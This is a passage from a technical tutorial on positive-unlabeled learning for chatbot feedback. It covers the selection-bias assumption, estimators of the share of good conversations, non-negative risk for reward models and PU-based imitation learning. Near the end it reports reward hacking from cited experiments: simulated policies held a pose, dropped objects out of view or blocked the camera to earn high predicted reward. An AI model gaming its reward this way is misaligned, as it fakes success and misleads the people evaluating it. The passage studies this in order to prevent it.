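3. Treat the top 4,500 as good. Together with the 1,500 labeled conversations, they form an estimated set of 6,000 good ones.
4. Measure how far the features of the labeled conversations differ from those of the estimated set.
5. Give each conversation in the estimated set an artificial label with probability 0.25, as if SCAR were true, and measure the difference again. Repeat this several hundred times.
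6. Reject SCAR if the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the artificial ones.

Teisseyre and colleagues tried four measures of difference and recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each feature, this is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, and the test adds up these gaps. With this measure, the test's false alarm rate stayed within the intended 5% on all seven real datasets. With two of the other measures, it exceeded 5% on some datasets.

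The test's detection rate varied widely. When the propensity depended on a single feature, the test always detected the violation of SCAR in a dataset of banknote measurements. In a breast cancer dataset, it detected a mild violation 24% of the time and a stronger one 74% of the time. When the propensity depended on all the features together, it detected a mild violation in a set of image segments only 6% of the time, about as often as it raises a false alarm. Failure to reject SCAR is therefore weak evidence that SCAR holds. Teisseyre and colleagues consider a missed violation the more serious error because it can lead to using SCAR methods where they fail, whereas SAR methods remain valid even if SCAR is true.

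The test also needs an accurate estimate of α. If the developer believed α to be 0.7, step 3 would treat 5,500 unlabeled conversations as good when only 4,500 are. At least 1,000 bad conversations would enter the estimated set and make it look different from the labeled one. In the experiments, overestimating α often caused false alarms, while underestimating it did less harm.

The ranking has a subtler weakness. The classifier predicts which conversations are labeled, and Teisseyre and colleagues justify using it to find good examples by assuming SCAR, which is the assumption being tested. In the earlier example of 4,000 good factual answers and 2,000 good chats, suppose the bad conversations consist of 3,000 factual answers and 1,000 chats that the classifier cannot tell from the good ones. Because chats are labeled more often, the classifier ranks every unlabeled chat above every unlabeled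 factual answer, and the estimated set of good conversations contains 3,000 of each. Chats make up 73% of the labeled conversations, and the test compares that with their 50% share of the estimated set instead of their 33% share of the truly good conversations. The test would still detect the bias here, but it could miss a milder one.

### Violations that labels cannot reveal

Some violations of SCAR can't be detected, however large the dataset. In the farewell example, the developer observes only that factual answers get labels at a rate of 0.00045 and farewells at a rate of 0.0018. Those rates fit the true account, in which factual answers are usually good but seldom get a heart. They fit equally well if SCAR holds with a propensity of 0.003 for everything, and 60% of farewells but only 15% of factual answers are good. The same ambiguity between α and c therefore exists within each type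 of conversation, and Bekker and colleagues note it for individual examples.

Outside information can show whether SCAR holds. Suppose half the messages are factual answers and half are farewells, and a review of randomly chosen messages shows that 75% are good. The overall label rate is 0.001125, so c must be 0.001125 / 0.75 = 0.0015. Under SCAR, the chance that a farewell is good would be 0.0018 / 0.0015 = 1.2, which is impossible, so SCAR is false. Teisseyre and colleagues' procedure has to start from α for the same reason. It works best when the features almost determine whether an example is good, so that differences in the label rate among good examples can only come from propensity. Conversations are a hard case because good and bad answers to the same question often look much alike.

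Thumbs-down ratings do not remove the ambiguity. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated users whose chance of rating an answer depended on its topic and on how satisfied they were, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. Many combinations of quality and response rates fitted the simulated ratings equally well. Without outside knowledge of response rates, every model they tried missed the true average quality by 22 to 33 percentage points. Rough prior information about how often users click thumbs-up, and how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up, reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

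Hidden causes can also reverse a ranking when nothing about the conversations affects labeling. Suppose only 10% of users ever click on hearts, and each answer they like has a 1% chance of getting one from them. A flattering answer pleases 90% of these users and 30% of everyone else. A plain answer pleases 30% of them and 80% of everyone else. Overall, the plain answer satisfies 75% of users and the flattering one 36%, yet the flattering answer gets three times as many hearts. If the log does not identify the users who click, no one can tell from the text or the labels that hearts reflect a minority's taste. Teisseyre and colleagues conclude that when labeling depends on variables missing from the data, modeling is impossible until someone supplies them.

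The labels can also miss an entire kind of good conversation. If no user sends a heart for a justified refusal, the labeled set contains no refusals, and giving more weight to the existing labels cannot add any. Kumar and Lambert explicitly assume that every kind of unlabeled positive has a similar labeled counterpart, and they warn that their method may otherwise underestimate the number of positives in the unlabeled data. The tests of SCAR also treat every label as correct, so they cannot detect praise for bad answers.

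The developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by having reviewers read a random sample of unlabeled conversations, pick out the good ones, and compare them with the labeled set. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) does this with findings that the original reports omitted and radiologists later confirmed. In the running example, about 80% of the good conversations that reviewers found would be factual answers, compared with 27% of the labeled set. The check still depends on the reviewers' judgment, and it can only compare features that somebody recorded.

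### Collecting labels so that SCAR holds

The surest way to satisfy SCAR is to choose conversations for labeling at random. In the running example, the developer could draw 2,500 of the 10,000 conversations at random and have reviewers label every good one. They would find about 1,500, so the counts would match the original table, but now each good conversation would have had the same 25% chance of a label. The share of good conversations in the sample, about 60%, would also provide an estimate of α.

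How the review is done matters as much as the random draw. Reviewers who may skip conversations will tend to skip long or technical ones, which lowers the propensity of good answers in those conversations. Propensity is also lower where reviewers have trouble recognizing good answers. If they recognize 95% of good answers to easy questions and 60% of good answers to hard ones, a 25% sample gives propensities of about 0.24 and 0.15. Matching reviewers to subjects they know reduces the difference. The sample should also come from the unfiltered log, because a good conversation that a filter has removed cannot get a label.

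The reviewers' other verdicts are worth keeping too. Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* that doctors test both healthy and sick patients but may record only the positive results, so the negative ones are lost. A reviewer who could not confirm that an answer was good has not shown that it was bad, so the log should mark it "reviewed, not confirmed".

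Reviewing some kinds of conversation at a higher rate than others can be a better use of reviewers' time. A developer who cares most about medical conversations might review 20% of those and 5% of the rest. SCAR then fails across the whole log, but the developer knows the propensities, at least if reviewers recognize all the good conversations they read. Bekker and Davis give the example of a hospital with a protocol for deciding whom to test, and show that a developer who knows the propensities can correct for them directly. The developer only has to record the sampling rates when selecting conversations for review.

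When labels have to come from users, the developer can randomize who is asked, for example by showing a rating request after a random 2% of conversations. The labels then don't depend on who notices a rating button. Some users will still ignore the request, and people may respond more readily after a pleasant chat than after a tax question. By recording every request, including the ignored ones, the developer can measure how response rates vary by topic and device. Paying a random subset of users to rate every answer would further reduce these differences.

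Demonstrations written by experts need separate care because they don't come from the log. Bekker and Davis note that SCAR is often a reasonable assumption when positives come from a separate source, but this requires the demonstrations to resemble a random sample of good conversations from real traffic. Experts who can write about anything will choose topics they know. Giving them randomly drawn user prompts corrects the mix of topics, but their prose will still differ from the model's, and a classifier trained to separate demonstrations from logged answers may learn to recognize the experts' style instead of good behavior. Labeling a random sample of the model's own answers is safer when the aim is to judge those answers.

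## Estimating how much of the unlabeled pool is good

Many PU methods need a value for α, the share of good conversations, to work out how many hidden positives to allow for. An error in α carries over into reward models, preference training and estimates of how often a model fails. A developer can estimate α from the labels, which requires extra assumptions, or have people read a random sample of the unlabeled conversations.

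### Why the labels leave α open

The labels determine only the product of α and the label frequency c, which is 0.15 in the running example. Assuming SCAR is not enough to determine α and c separately. Suppose the log contains three kinds of conversation, and a classifier can distinguish the kinds but not good from bad conversations within a kind.

| | Conversations | Good | Labeled | Label rate |
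|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversions | 3,600 | 3,600 | 900 | 0.25 |
| Health answers | 4,800 | 2,400 | 600 | 0.125 |
| Garbled replies | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 0.15 |

The developer sees every column except "Good". The label rates are consistent with the true value of c, 0.25, which makes α 0.6. They are equally consistent with a c of 0.5, in which case half of the unit conversions and a quarter of the health answers are good, and α is 0.3. If c is 1, only the 1,500 labeled conversations are good, and α is 0.15. But c can't be lower than 0.25, because more unit conversions would then have to be good than there are in total. The developer can therefore conclude from the labels only that α is between 0.15 and 0.6.

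*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the general argument. If we take any pool of good and bad conversations and reclassify a random part of the good ones as bad, the pool is unchanged and the remaining good conversations look the same as before, but α is smaller.

### Assumptions that fix α

The usual solution is to pick the highest value in the range. Bekker and colleagues observe that the standard assumptions all lead us to explain missing labels by a low label frequency as far as possible, and only then by a shortage of positives. Some of these assumptions place stricter conditions on the data than others.

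The strongest assumption is that good and bad conversations do not overlap, so the recorded features always distinguish them. Conversations routinely violate this. A health answer with the wrong dose can read exactly like one with the right dose, and an invented citation looks like a real one to a classifier that cannot look it up.

A weaker assumption is that some region of the data contains only positives. In the table, all unit conversions are good, so their label rate equals c, and c can be estimated from them despite the overlap among health answers. A chatbot log may well contain such a region if the model is very reliable at some simple task.

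The assumption fails if every kind of conversation includes some model errors that the classifier cannot detect. If even the best region is only 90% good, its label rate is 0.9 times c, and a true α of 0.6 is estimated as 0.67. Irreducibility, the weakest standard assumption, also fails if such errors are spread evenly, because it requires that no subset of the bad conversations have the same mix of features as the good ones.

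### The Elkan–Noto estimator

The best-known estimator comes from Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008). It works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the labeled conversations.
2. Train a classifier on the rest of the log to predict the probability that a conversation has a label.
3. Average its predictions over the labeled conversations set aside. This average is the estimate of c.
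4. Divide the labeled share of the log by c to get α.

If good and bad conversations do not overlap and SCAR holds, an ideal classifier gives every good conversation a score of 0.25, so the average is also 0.25 and α is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) explains that the average is valid because SCAR makes the labeled positives representative of all positives.

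With the overlap in the table, an ideal classifier gives unit conversions 0.25 and health answers 0.125. Of the labeled conversations, 900 are unit conversions and 600 are health answers, so the average is

(900 × 0.25 + 600 × 0.125) / 1,500 = 0.20

and the estimate of α rises to 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. The classifier has made no mistake. Half of the health answers are bad, so the good ones get lower scores, and the method misreads this as users labeling less often.

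Bekker and Davis add that the method needs a well-calibrated classifier, meaning that a quarter of the conversations with a score of 0.25 are labeled. An overconfident classifier that averaged 0.30 on the labeled conversations would give an α of 0.5. They also describe a variant that uses the highest score as c instead of the average. This gives 0.25 and the correct α in the table, but with real data a single stray score can determine the result.

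Another early approach, partial matching, scales the distribution of the labeled positives until it fits the whole pool as closely as possible. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) notes that this also tends to overestimate α when the classes overlap. Later versions penalize any α that implies the pool has more good conversations of some kind than total conversations of that kind.

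### Best-Bin Estimation

Garg and colleagues designed Best-Bin Estimation (BBE) to need only a region of nearly pure positives, which the classifier finds by itself:

1. Split the labeled conversations and the pool into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to separate labeled conversations from the pool.
3. Score the held-out conversations.
4. For each possible threshold, compute the share of labeled conversations that score above it and the share of the pool that does.
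5. Divide the pool's share by the labeled share.
6. Choose the threshold where this ratio, plus a margin for sampling error, is smallest. The ratio at that threshold is the estimate of α.

BBE is a two-sample method, so the developer should first add the labeled conversations back to the pool. With the kinds of conversation in the table, the calculation is:

| Conversations above the threshold | Share of labeled | Share of pool | Ratio |
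|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversions | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Unit conversions and health answers | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The smallest ratio is 0.60, the true α. In general the ratio equals

α + (1 − α) × (share of bad conversations above the threshold) / (share of good conversations above it)

so it is correct when no bad conversations score above the threshold and too high otherwise.

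A very high threshold excludes more bad conversations but leaves few labeled conversations to count, so BBE adds the margin. If the developer holds out half of the running example's data and sets the margin at the 90% confidence level, the margin is about 0.11 when 60% of labeled conversations score above the threshold. When only 5% do, the margin is about 1.4, which makes that threshold useless.

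Garg and colleagues tested BBE on data where half of the unlabeled examples were positive. On movie reviews, whose sentiment is fairly obvious, BBE was off by 1.1 percentage points on average and Elkan–Noto by 12. On small photographs of dogs and cats, BBE was off by 13 to 18 points and Elkan–Noto by 23 to 25. These figures are optimistic for both methods because the researchers used true labels to decide when to stop training the classifier. A developer without negative labels cannot do that, and a large neural network trained for too long memorizes which examples are unlabeled and gives the hidden positives low scores.

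Their remedy, (TED)ⁿ, repeatedly estimates α with BBE, drops that share of the unlabeled examples (highest-scoring first), and trains on the rest as negatives. Without help from true labels, its estimate was off by 0.8 points on the movie reviews and by 7 to 8 points on the dogs and cats. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* uses BBE to estimate α for preference training, though its method works with any estimator.

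### PULSNAR, for labels that break SCAR

BBE and Elkan–Noto both rely on SCAR. Recall the example in which users labeled 10% of 4,000 good factual answers and 55% of 2,000 good chats. Even if good and bad conversations do not overlap at all, both estimates are far too low:

| | True α | Elkan–Noto | BBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR holds, no overlap | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SCAR holds, health answers overlap | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
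| Chats labeled more often, no overlap | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

These figures assume ideal classifiers and unlimited data. BBE does worse in the last row because it finds the region where labels are densest, which in that row is the chats, and applies their label rate of 0.55 to everything. Since overlap raises an estimate and uneven labeling lowers it, a plausible value may result from two errors that partly cancel.

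Kumar and Lambert developed PULSNAR for this situation. It trains a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled examples, then uses the classifier's most important features to divide the labeled positives into clusters. Each cluster is meant to hold one type of positive with a roughly constant propensity. For each cluster, PULSNAR estimates what fraction of the unlabeled pool is of that type, then adds up the fractions.

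The estimate for each cluster comes from a simpler method, PULSCAR, which compares the distributions of classifier scores for labeled and unlabeled examples. PULSCAR scales up the labeled distribution until it touches the unlabeled one, because scaling it further would imply a negative number of bad examples at some score. In one simulation where 10% of the unlabeled pool was positive, PULSCAR estimated 10.7%.

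In the example of chats and factual answers, PULSNAR would ideally find two clusters. Of the 8,500 unlabeled conversations, 3,600 (42%) are good factual answers and 900 (11%) are good chats, for a total of 53%. Kumar and Lambert use α for this share, which corresponds to 60% of the whole log being good.

In Kumar and Lambert's simulations with five types of positive, PULSNAR found five or six clusters and came close to the true share of positives at every level from 1% to 50%. The SCAR-based methods overestimated or underestimated it at some or all levels. But the developer has to know beforehand that SCAR fails, because the clustering step always returns at least two clusters, and if SCAR holds, PULSNAR can count nearly identical positives twice.

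The most informative test comes from medicine. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.3 million US veterans, of whom 24,625 had a diagnostic code for self-harm. PULSCAR estimated that 1.65% of the others had a history of self-harm, and PULSNAR estimated 8.77%. Four reviewers then read the charts of 97 patients without a code, chosen to cover the range of predicted probabilities. PULSNAR's probabilities implied about 48 cases, and the reviewers agreed on 39. Adjusting the predictions to match the chart review lowered PULSNAR's estimate to 6.18% (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 8.74%).

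By that standard, PULSNAR's estimate was about 40% too high, while the SCAR-based estimate was too low by a factor of almost four. Kumar and colleagues argue that the overestimate is expected because PULSNAR gives an upper bound. But Kumar and Lambert had warned that the clustering means the estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

A narrow confidence interval is no substitute for such a check. *Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Kumar, Moomtaheen and colleagues, 2025) used PULSNAR on 3.3 million patients and estimated that 3.78% of those without a diagnosis had the disorder, with an interval of 3.76% to 3.80%. The interval came from repeating the procedure 40 times, so it reflects variation between runs but not any error they all share, such as a wrong assumption about who gets diagnosed.

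### Reading a random sample

A direct audit needs neither SCAR nor a pure region. The developer draws 200 of the 8,500 unlabeled conversations at random, and reviewers judge each one. If they find 106 good ones, the estimated share is 53%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points either way. Adding back the labeled conversations gives α = (1,500 + 0.53 × 8,500) / 10,000 ≈ 0.60, with a range of about 0.54 to 0.66. That is enough to reject the Elkan–Noto estimate of 0.75. Halving the margin takes four times as many conversations.

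An estimator can still be more precise than an audit when the classes are easy to separate. Reviewers would have to read about 1,300 examples to match BBE's average error on the movie reviews, though 200 would easily beat it on the dogs and cats. A developer can't tell from the unlabeled data which case applies, and so needs an audit to find out whether the estimator can be trusted. For ordinary conversations, where overlap and uneven labeling are both likely, the audit is the better default whenever reviewers can recognize failures.

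Audits are less informative when one class is rare or reading is slow. If 1% of unlabeled conversations are bad, a sample of 200 will contain about two, and finding two is compatible with any rate from 0.1% to 3.6%. In the veterans study, each chart took between 25 minutes and two hours to review, and a simple random sample of 97 would have contained only about six cases. Choosing charts across the range of predicted probabilities gave the reviewers many more. Developers can likewise use the classifier to choose which long agent transcripts people read, then use those readers' judgments to correct the classifier's estimate.

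### When reviewers miss failures

The margin of error accounts only for random variation in which conversations are sampled, not for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers recognize every good conversation but also pass half of the bad ones, because the errors are plausible and take expertise to spot. They would count 2,000 of the 4,000 bad conversations as good, and the estimate of α would be about 0.80 instead of 0.60. Reviewing more conversations would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near 0.80.

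A developer who knows the reviewers' error rates can correct for them:

true share = (observed share − f) / (t − f)

Here t is the share of good conversations that reviewers pass, and f is the share of bad ones they pass. With t = 1 and f = 0.5, the observed 76% becomes the correct 53%, but the margin of error doubles. If reviewers pass bad conversations as often as good ones, the formula divides by zero, and the audit contains no information about α. Measuring f requires some conversations known to be bad. The developer can create them by planting errors in good answers, although planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones.

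Careful reviewers make mistakes too. In the veterans study, at least one of the four reviewers missed the evidence in 11 of the 39 positive charts. The largest disagreement was over whether punching a wall counts as self-harm if the patient stated no such intent, which is a question of definition. Reviewers of conversations face similar questions, such as whether a correct answer that leaves out an important warning is good. Settling these questions before the audit and having two people read each conversation at least makes disagreement visible. Poor judgment can also affect the label-based estimators, because somebody had to judge the labeled conversations.

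### One α for each topic and each model

An overall α can hide large differences between types of traffic. If half of the traffic is small talk and half is legal questions, an α of 0.6 could mean that 90% of the small talk responses are good but only 30% of the legal answers are. A method that used 0.6 for both would assume twice as many good legal answers as there are.

Estimating α by topic also helps with uneven labeling. Bekker and colleagues show that if propensity depends only on a few known features, the developer can split the data by those features and use SCAR methods within each part. Each part still needs an assumption such as a pure region, and the number of parts multiplies with every added feature. Splitting an audit also makes each estimate less precise. If 200 conversations are spread over ten topics, each topic gets 20 and a margin of error of about 22 percentage points,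 compared with about 10 points for 100 conversations from a single topic. Separate audits therefore make sense only for topics where α probably differs or where errors matter most.

Each new version of the model requires a new estimate of α, because α depends on the model's answers as well as the users' questions. Suppose an update raises the number of good conversations from 6,000 to 7,500, while a redesigned page makes the rating button harder to find and c falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The log will again contain 1,500 labels. A developer who reuses the old c will compute α = 0.6 and miss the improvement. Training on the corrected data also changes the policy's mix of good and bad answers, so the next round requires a fresh sample from the new policy.

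## Training a reward model from good and unlabeled conversations

A developer can train a reward model using the labels, an account of how they arose and an estimate of α. The simplest kind is a classifier that scores each conversation between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). Classifiers normally learn from examples of both classes, but here only good conversations are labeled, so the developer has to decide how to use the 8,500 unlabeled ones in training.

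### Counting unlabeled conversations as bad

The quickest approach is to set the target to 1 for labeled conversations and 0 for all others, as Han and colleagues did with heart reactions at Meta. Under SCAR, an ideal classifier trained on these targets still ranks conversations correctly.

A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several candidate answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores, because developers usually subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from its starting point. With c = 0.25, every score is a quarter of its proper size, so the penalty has four times its intended weight relative to the scores. Dividing the scores by c corrects this.

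A large neural network can fall short of this ideal by memorizing the 1,500 labeled conversations and scoring everything else near 0, including the good conversations that are unlabeled. It then fits the training targets perfectly but is useless as a reward model on new conversations.

### Subtracting the hidden positives

PU learning changes the quantity that training minimizes. This quantity is the risk, meaning the classifier's average loss over the whole population, where the loss measures how wrong a score is. Du Plessis and colleagues showed in 2014 and 2015 how to estimate the risk without labeled negatives, and Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, adapted the method to neural networks. The derivation uses four averages:

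- G₊ is the average loss on good conversations when the target is "good".
- G₋ is the average loss on good conversations when the target is "bad".
- B₋ is the average loss on bad conversations when the target is "bad".
- U₋ is the average loss on the whole population when the target is "bad".

A developer with labels for both classes would compute the risk directly:

risk = α · G₊ + (1 − α) · B₋

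Without labeled negatives, B₋ is unknown. But the population is a mixture of good and bad conversations, so

U₋ = α · G₋ + (1 − α) · B₋

and therefore

(1 − α) · B₋ = U₋ − α · G₋

In words, the bad conversations' contribution to the risk equals the loss from calling everything bad, minus α times the loss from calling good conversations bad. Substituting this into the first formula gives

risk = α · G₊ + U₋ − α · G₋

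The developer can estimate G₊ and G₋ from the labeled conversations and U₋ from the pool. The first two estimates rely on SCAR because they use the labeled conversations to represent all good ones. The pool must also have the same mix of good and bad conversations as the population, so the developer puts the 1,500 labeled conversations back into it.

Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of good conversations and 20% of bad ones, and each mistake has a loss of 1. It accepts 5,400 good and 800 bad conversations, or 62% of the pool, so U₋ is 0.62. It accepts 90% of the labeled conversations, so G₋ is 0.9 and G₊ is 0.1. The estimated risk is 0.06 + 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.14. The classifier actually rejects 600 good conversations and accepts 800 bad ones, so it is wrong on 14% of the 10,000.

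### When the estimate falls below zero

Now suppose that a network has memorized the 1,500 labeled conversations and accepts nothing else. G₊ is 0 and G₋ is 1, because it accepts every labeled conversation. It accepts 1,500 of the 10,000 conversations in the pool, so U₋ is 0.15. The estimated contribution of the bad conversations is

0.15 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.45

and the estimated risk is also −0.45. An average loss cannot be negative. The network's true risk is +0.45, since it rejects 4,500 good conversations, but training looks for the lowest estimate and so prefers this network to the useful classifier at 0.14. With a loss that has no upper limit, such as the logarithmic loss common in deep learning, the network can lower the estimate forever by becoming more and more confident about the memorized conversations.

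Kiryo and colleagues showed this failure by training a small neural network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. The estimated risk on the training data kept falling until it was negative. On new digits, the network at first did better than one trained on 100 labeled even and 50 labeled odd digits, but it ended up doing worse. A linear model, which is too simple to memorize the data, did not have this problem.

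Their correction replaces any negative value of the second part with zero:

risk = α · G₊ + max(0, U₋ − α · G₋)

During training, the developer computes the difference U₋ − α · G₋ on each small batch of data. If it falls below zero, or below a small tolerance, the next update runs in reverse to raise it. The memorizing network can satisfy this rule only by accepting more of the pool. If each mistake counts as 1, a classifier that accepts every labeled conversation must also accept at least 60% of the pool to keep the difference at or above zero, so α sets the minimum share of the pool it must accept.

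The quota sets how many unlabeled conversations the classifier should accept (4,500) but not which ones. Xu and Denil (2019) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* that the selection depends on the classifier's built-in tendencies. A pretrained language model may group conversations by correctness or by tone, and the formula has no term that favors correctness.

The correction overstates the risk on average because it raises estimates below zero to zero and leaves the others alone. Kiryo and colleagues prove that for any fixed classifier this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow, if the classifier's true loss on negatives is above zero. In small batches, noise can also set off the reversal when nothing is wrong. With 15 labeled conversations and 100 from the pool in each batch, the estimate for the useful classifier above would fall below zero in about one batch in ten.

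Other researchers find the correction incomplete. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that minimizing these risk estimates penalizes negatives too little. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) keeps the non-negative form but changes the loss to handle unequal class sizes and hidden positives that closely resemble negatives.

### What the unlabeled pool is worth

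Kiryo and colleagues trained networks with the non-negative correction on 1,000 labeled positives and an unlabeled pool of about 11,000 to 400,000 examples. On three of four datasets, these networks beat ordinary classifiers trained on the same number of positives and roughly 250 to 560 labeled negatives. On the fourth, a collection of newsgroup posts, they matched the ordinary classifiers. The researchers used a theoretical result to choose a number of negatives at which PU learning could win.

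That result is useful for planning. It compares upper limits on the error of the two approaches, and PU learning has the lower limit when

α / √(labeled positives) + 1 / √(pool size) < (1 − α) / √(labeled negatives)

For the running example, the left side is 0.6 / √1,500 + 1 / √10,000 ≈ 0.0255. The right side equals this at about 246 labeled negatives, so by this measure the whole pool is about as useful as 246 confirmed bad conversations. Reviewers could find that many by reading some 520 unlabeled ones. The comparison is rough because it uses bounds on the error and assumes a classifier of limited flexibility. It also assumes that SCAR holds and α is correct, which favors PU learning. A developer whose reviewers can recognize failures should therefore consider labeling a few hundred of them before relying on the correction.

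Kiryo and colleagues also trained with values of α from 20% too low to 20% too high. On the handwritten digits, accuracy fell in both directions, but more when α was too low. On the other three datasets, a value 10% too high did at least as well as the true one, and on small photographs a value 20% too high did best. They suggest that a higher α keeps training further from the uncorrected estimate, which overfits. These results are somewhat reassuring about moderate errors, such as an audit that puts α at 0.66 instead of 0.60, but the experiments didn't cover the much larger errors that uneven labeling can cause.

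### Weighting each conversation

Elkan and Noto proposed a different use of the same assumptions. Their method first trains a classifier to predict the chance g that a conversation has a label. Under SCAR, the conversation's chance of being good is g/c. A share 1 − c of good conversations has no label, so the chance that a conversation is both good and unlabeled is (1 − c) · g/c. Dividing by the chance that it is unlabeled, 1 − g, gives the chance that an unlabeled conversation is good:

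w = ((1 − c) / c) · (g / (1 − g))

The developer then trains a second classifier. As *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) explains, the training data include each labeled conversation once, as a positive, and each unlabeled conversation twice, as a positive with weight w and as a negative with weight 1 − w.

In the earlier example of a log with three kinds of conversation, health answers had a label rate of 0.125 and c was 0.25. The formula gives w = 3 × 0.125/0.875 ≈ 0.43, which is correct because 1,800 of the 4,200 unlabeled health answers were good. Unit conversions get a weight of 1 and garbled replies a weight of 0.

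As long as w stays between 0 and 1, no weight is negative, so the risk cannot fall below zero. But the method depends on accurate values of g and c. If the first classifier memorizes the labeled conversations, g is near 0 for every hidden positive, and the method again counts unlabeled conversations as bad. If the developer uses the Elkan–Noto estimate of c for that log, 0.20, the weight for health answers rises to 0.57 and the weight for unit conversions to 1.33. A correct weight cannot exceed 1, so many weights above 1 are a sign that c is too low or g is poorly calibrated.

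When propensities differ between conversations, no single c is correct for all of them. Bekker and colleagues correct for this by basing each labeled conversation's weight on its own propensity, e(x). A labeled conversation with propensity 0.1 represents ten good conversations, nine of them unlabeled, so it counts as ten positives and minus nine negatives. Each unlabeled conversation counts as one negative.

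In the example where users labeled 400 of 4,000 good factual answers and 1,100 of 2,000 good chats, each labeled factual answer counts as 10 positives and each labeled chat as 1.82. This brings the totals to 4,000 and 2,000, which restores the true mix. The subtracted negatives add up to 4,500, the number of hidden positives. If every propensity is 0.25, the calculation reduces to the PU risk formula.

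The correction is less reliable when propensities are low. Weights this uneven make the 1,500 labels about as informative as 825 random ones. In the farewell example, a factual answer had a propensity of 0.0005, so each labeled one would count as 2,000 positives, and a single heart on a false answer would do as much damage as 2,000 mistakes. The negative weights also mean that the risk estimate can again fall below zero. Propensity weighting is most practical when the developer set the propensities by choosing which conversations to review.

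### Picking out "reliable negatives"

Some methods search the unlabeled pool for conversations that are almost certainly bad, then train an ordinary classifier on those and the labeled positives. Kiryo and colleagues remark that such methods depend heavily on the rule for finding the negatives. A common rule is to use a first classifier to pick the conversations that look least like the labeled ones. The second classifier learns from those negatives, so it tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. For example, if no user ever praised a justified refusal, refusals will look unlike the labeled conversations, and the rule will select them as negatives.

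Even if the rule selects only bad conversations as negatives, the reward model may learn little from them. In the log with three kinds of conversation, the rule would select the 1,600 garbled replies. A reward model trained on those would learn to reject garbled text, but it would learn nothing about the 2,400 bad health answers, which resemble the good ones. An audit of the selected negatives would detect good conversations chosen by mistake, but not the absence of the bad health answers.

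### A policy's own outputs are unlabeled

The unlabeled conversations so far came from a log. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new unlabeled conversations, and the developer must decide how to treat them.

Adversarial imitation learning treats the policy's own behavior as negative examples. Its best-known form is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes GAIL as a game between two models. A discriminator learns to tell expert behavior from the policy's, and the policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behavior as expert. The two train in alternation, so the discriminator serves as a reward model that changes with the policy.

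Xu and Denil saw a flaw in this. Early in training, the policy fails at almost everything, so counting its behavior as bad does little harm. But as the policy improves, the discriminator is still trained to label its successes as negative. The discriminator then learns to distinguish the policy from the expert by irrelevant details, such as the lighting in a video, and gives the policy low rewards whatever the policy does. Xu and Denil instead treat the expert demonstrations as positive and the policy's behavior as unlabeled, and train the discriminator with the non-negative PU risk. The discriminator then has to separate success from failure instead of expert from policy.

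They tested this on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another with the arm. The discriminator saw only camera images. A policy trained on the true reward supplied 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking.

All versions learned to walk almost as well as the expert. On lifting, plain GAIL failed from the start. GAIL learned when the images were heavily altered to make memorizing harder, but the PU version learned faster and ended near the expert's level. On stacking, the PU version beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not master the task.

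The discriminators' scores on held-out demonstrations explain the difference. On the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer new ones from the same expert. The PU discriminator accepted all the demonstrations, both old and new. Anyone training a reward model on positives can run this check without labeled negatives by holding out some of the labeled conversations and watching whether their scores fall below those of the labeled conversations used in training.

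The PU version probably helps mainly by keeping the discriminator from memorizing the demonstrations. With unlimited data, an ideal GAIL discriminator and an ideal PU classifier would rank behaviors identically, because both give higher scores to behaviors that are more frequent in the expert's data relative to the policy's. The PU correction should therefore matter most when there are few demonstrations and the discriminator is large.

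### Rewards that are too high or too low

Xu and Denil applied the same idea to a reward model trained on examples with known rewards. Such a model can badly overestimate the reward in situations unlike its training data, and training will lead the policy into those situations. Their walking figure earned high predicted rewards by holding a walking pose without moving. The lifting arm dropped the object while its gripper was outside the camera's view, and the stacking arm blocked the camera's view of the objects.

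They added a second classifier to predict whether the reward model was reliable in a given situation. Its positive examples were situations with known rewards, and its unlabeled examples came from the policy's experience. The policy received zero reward wherever the classifier predicted that the reward model was unreliable.

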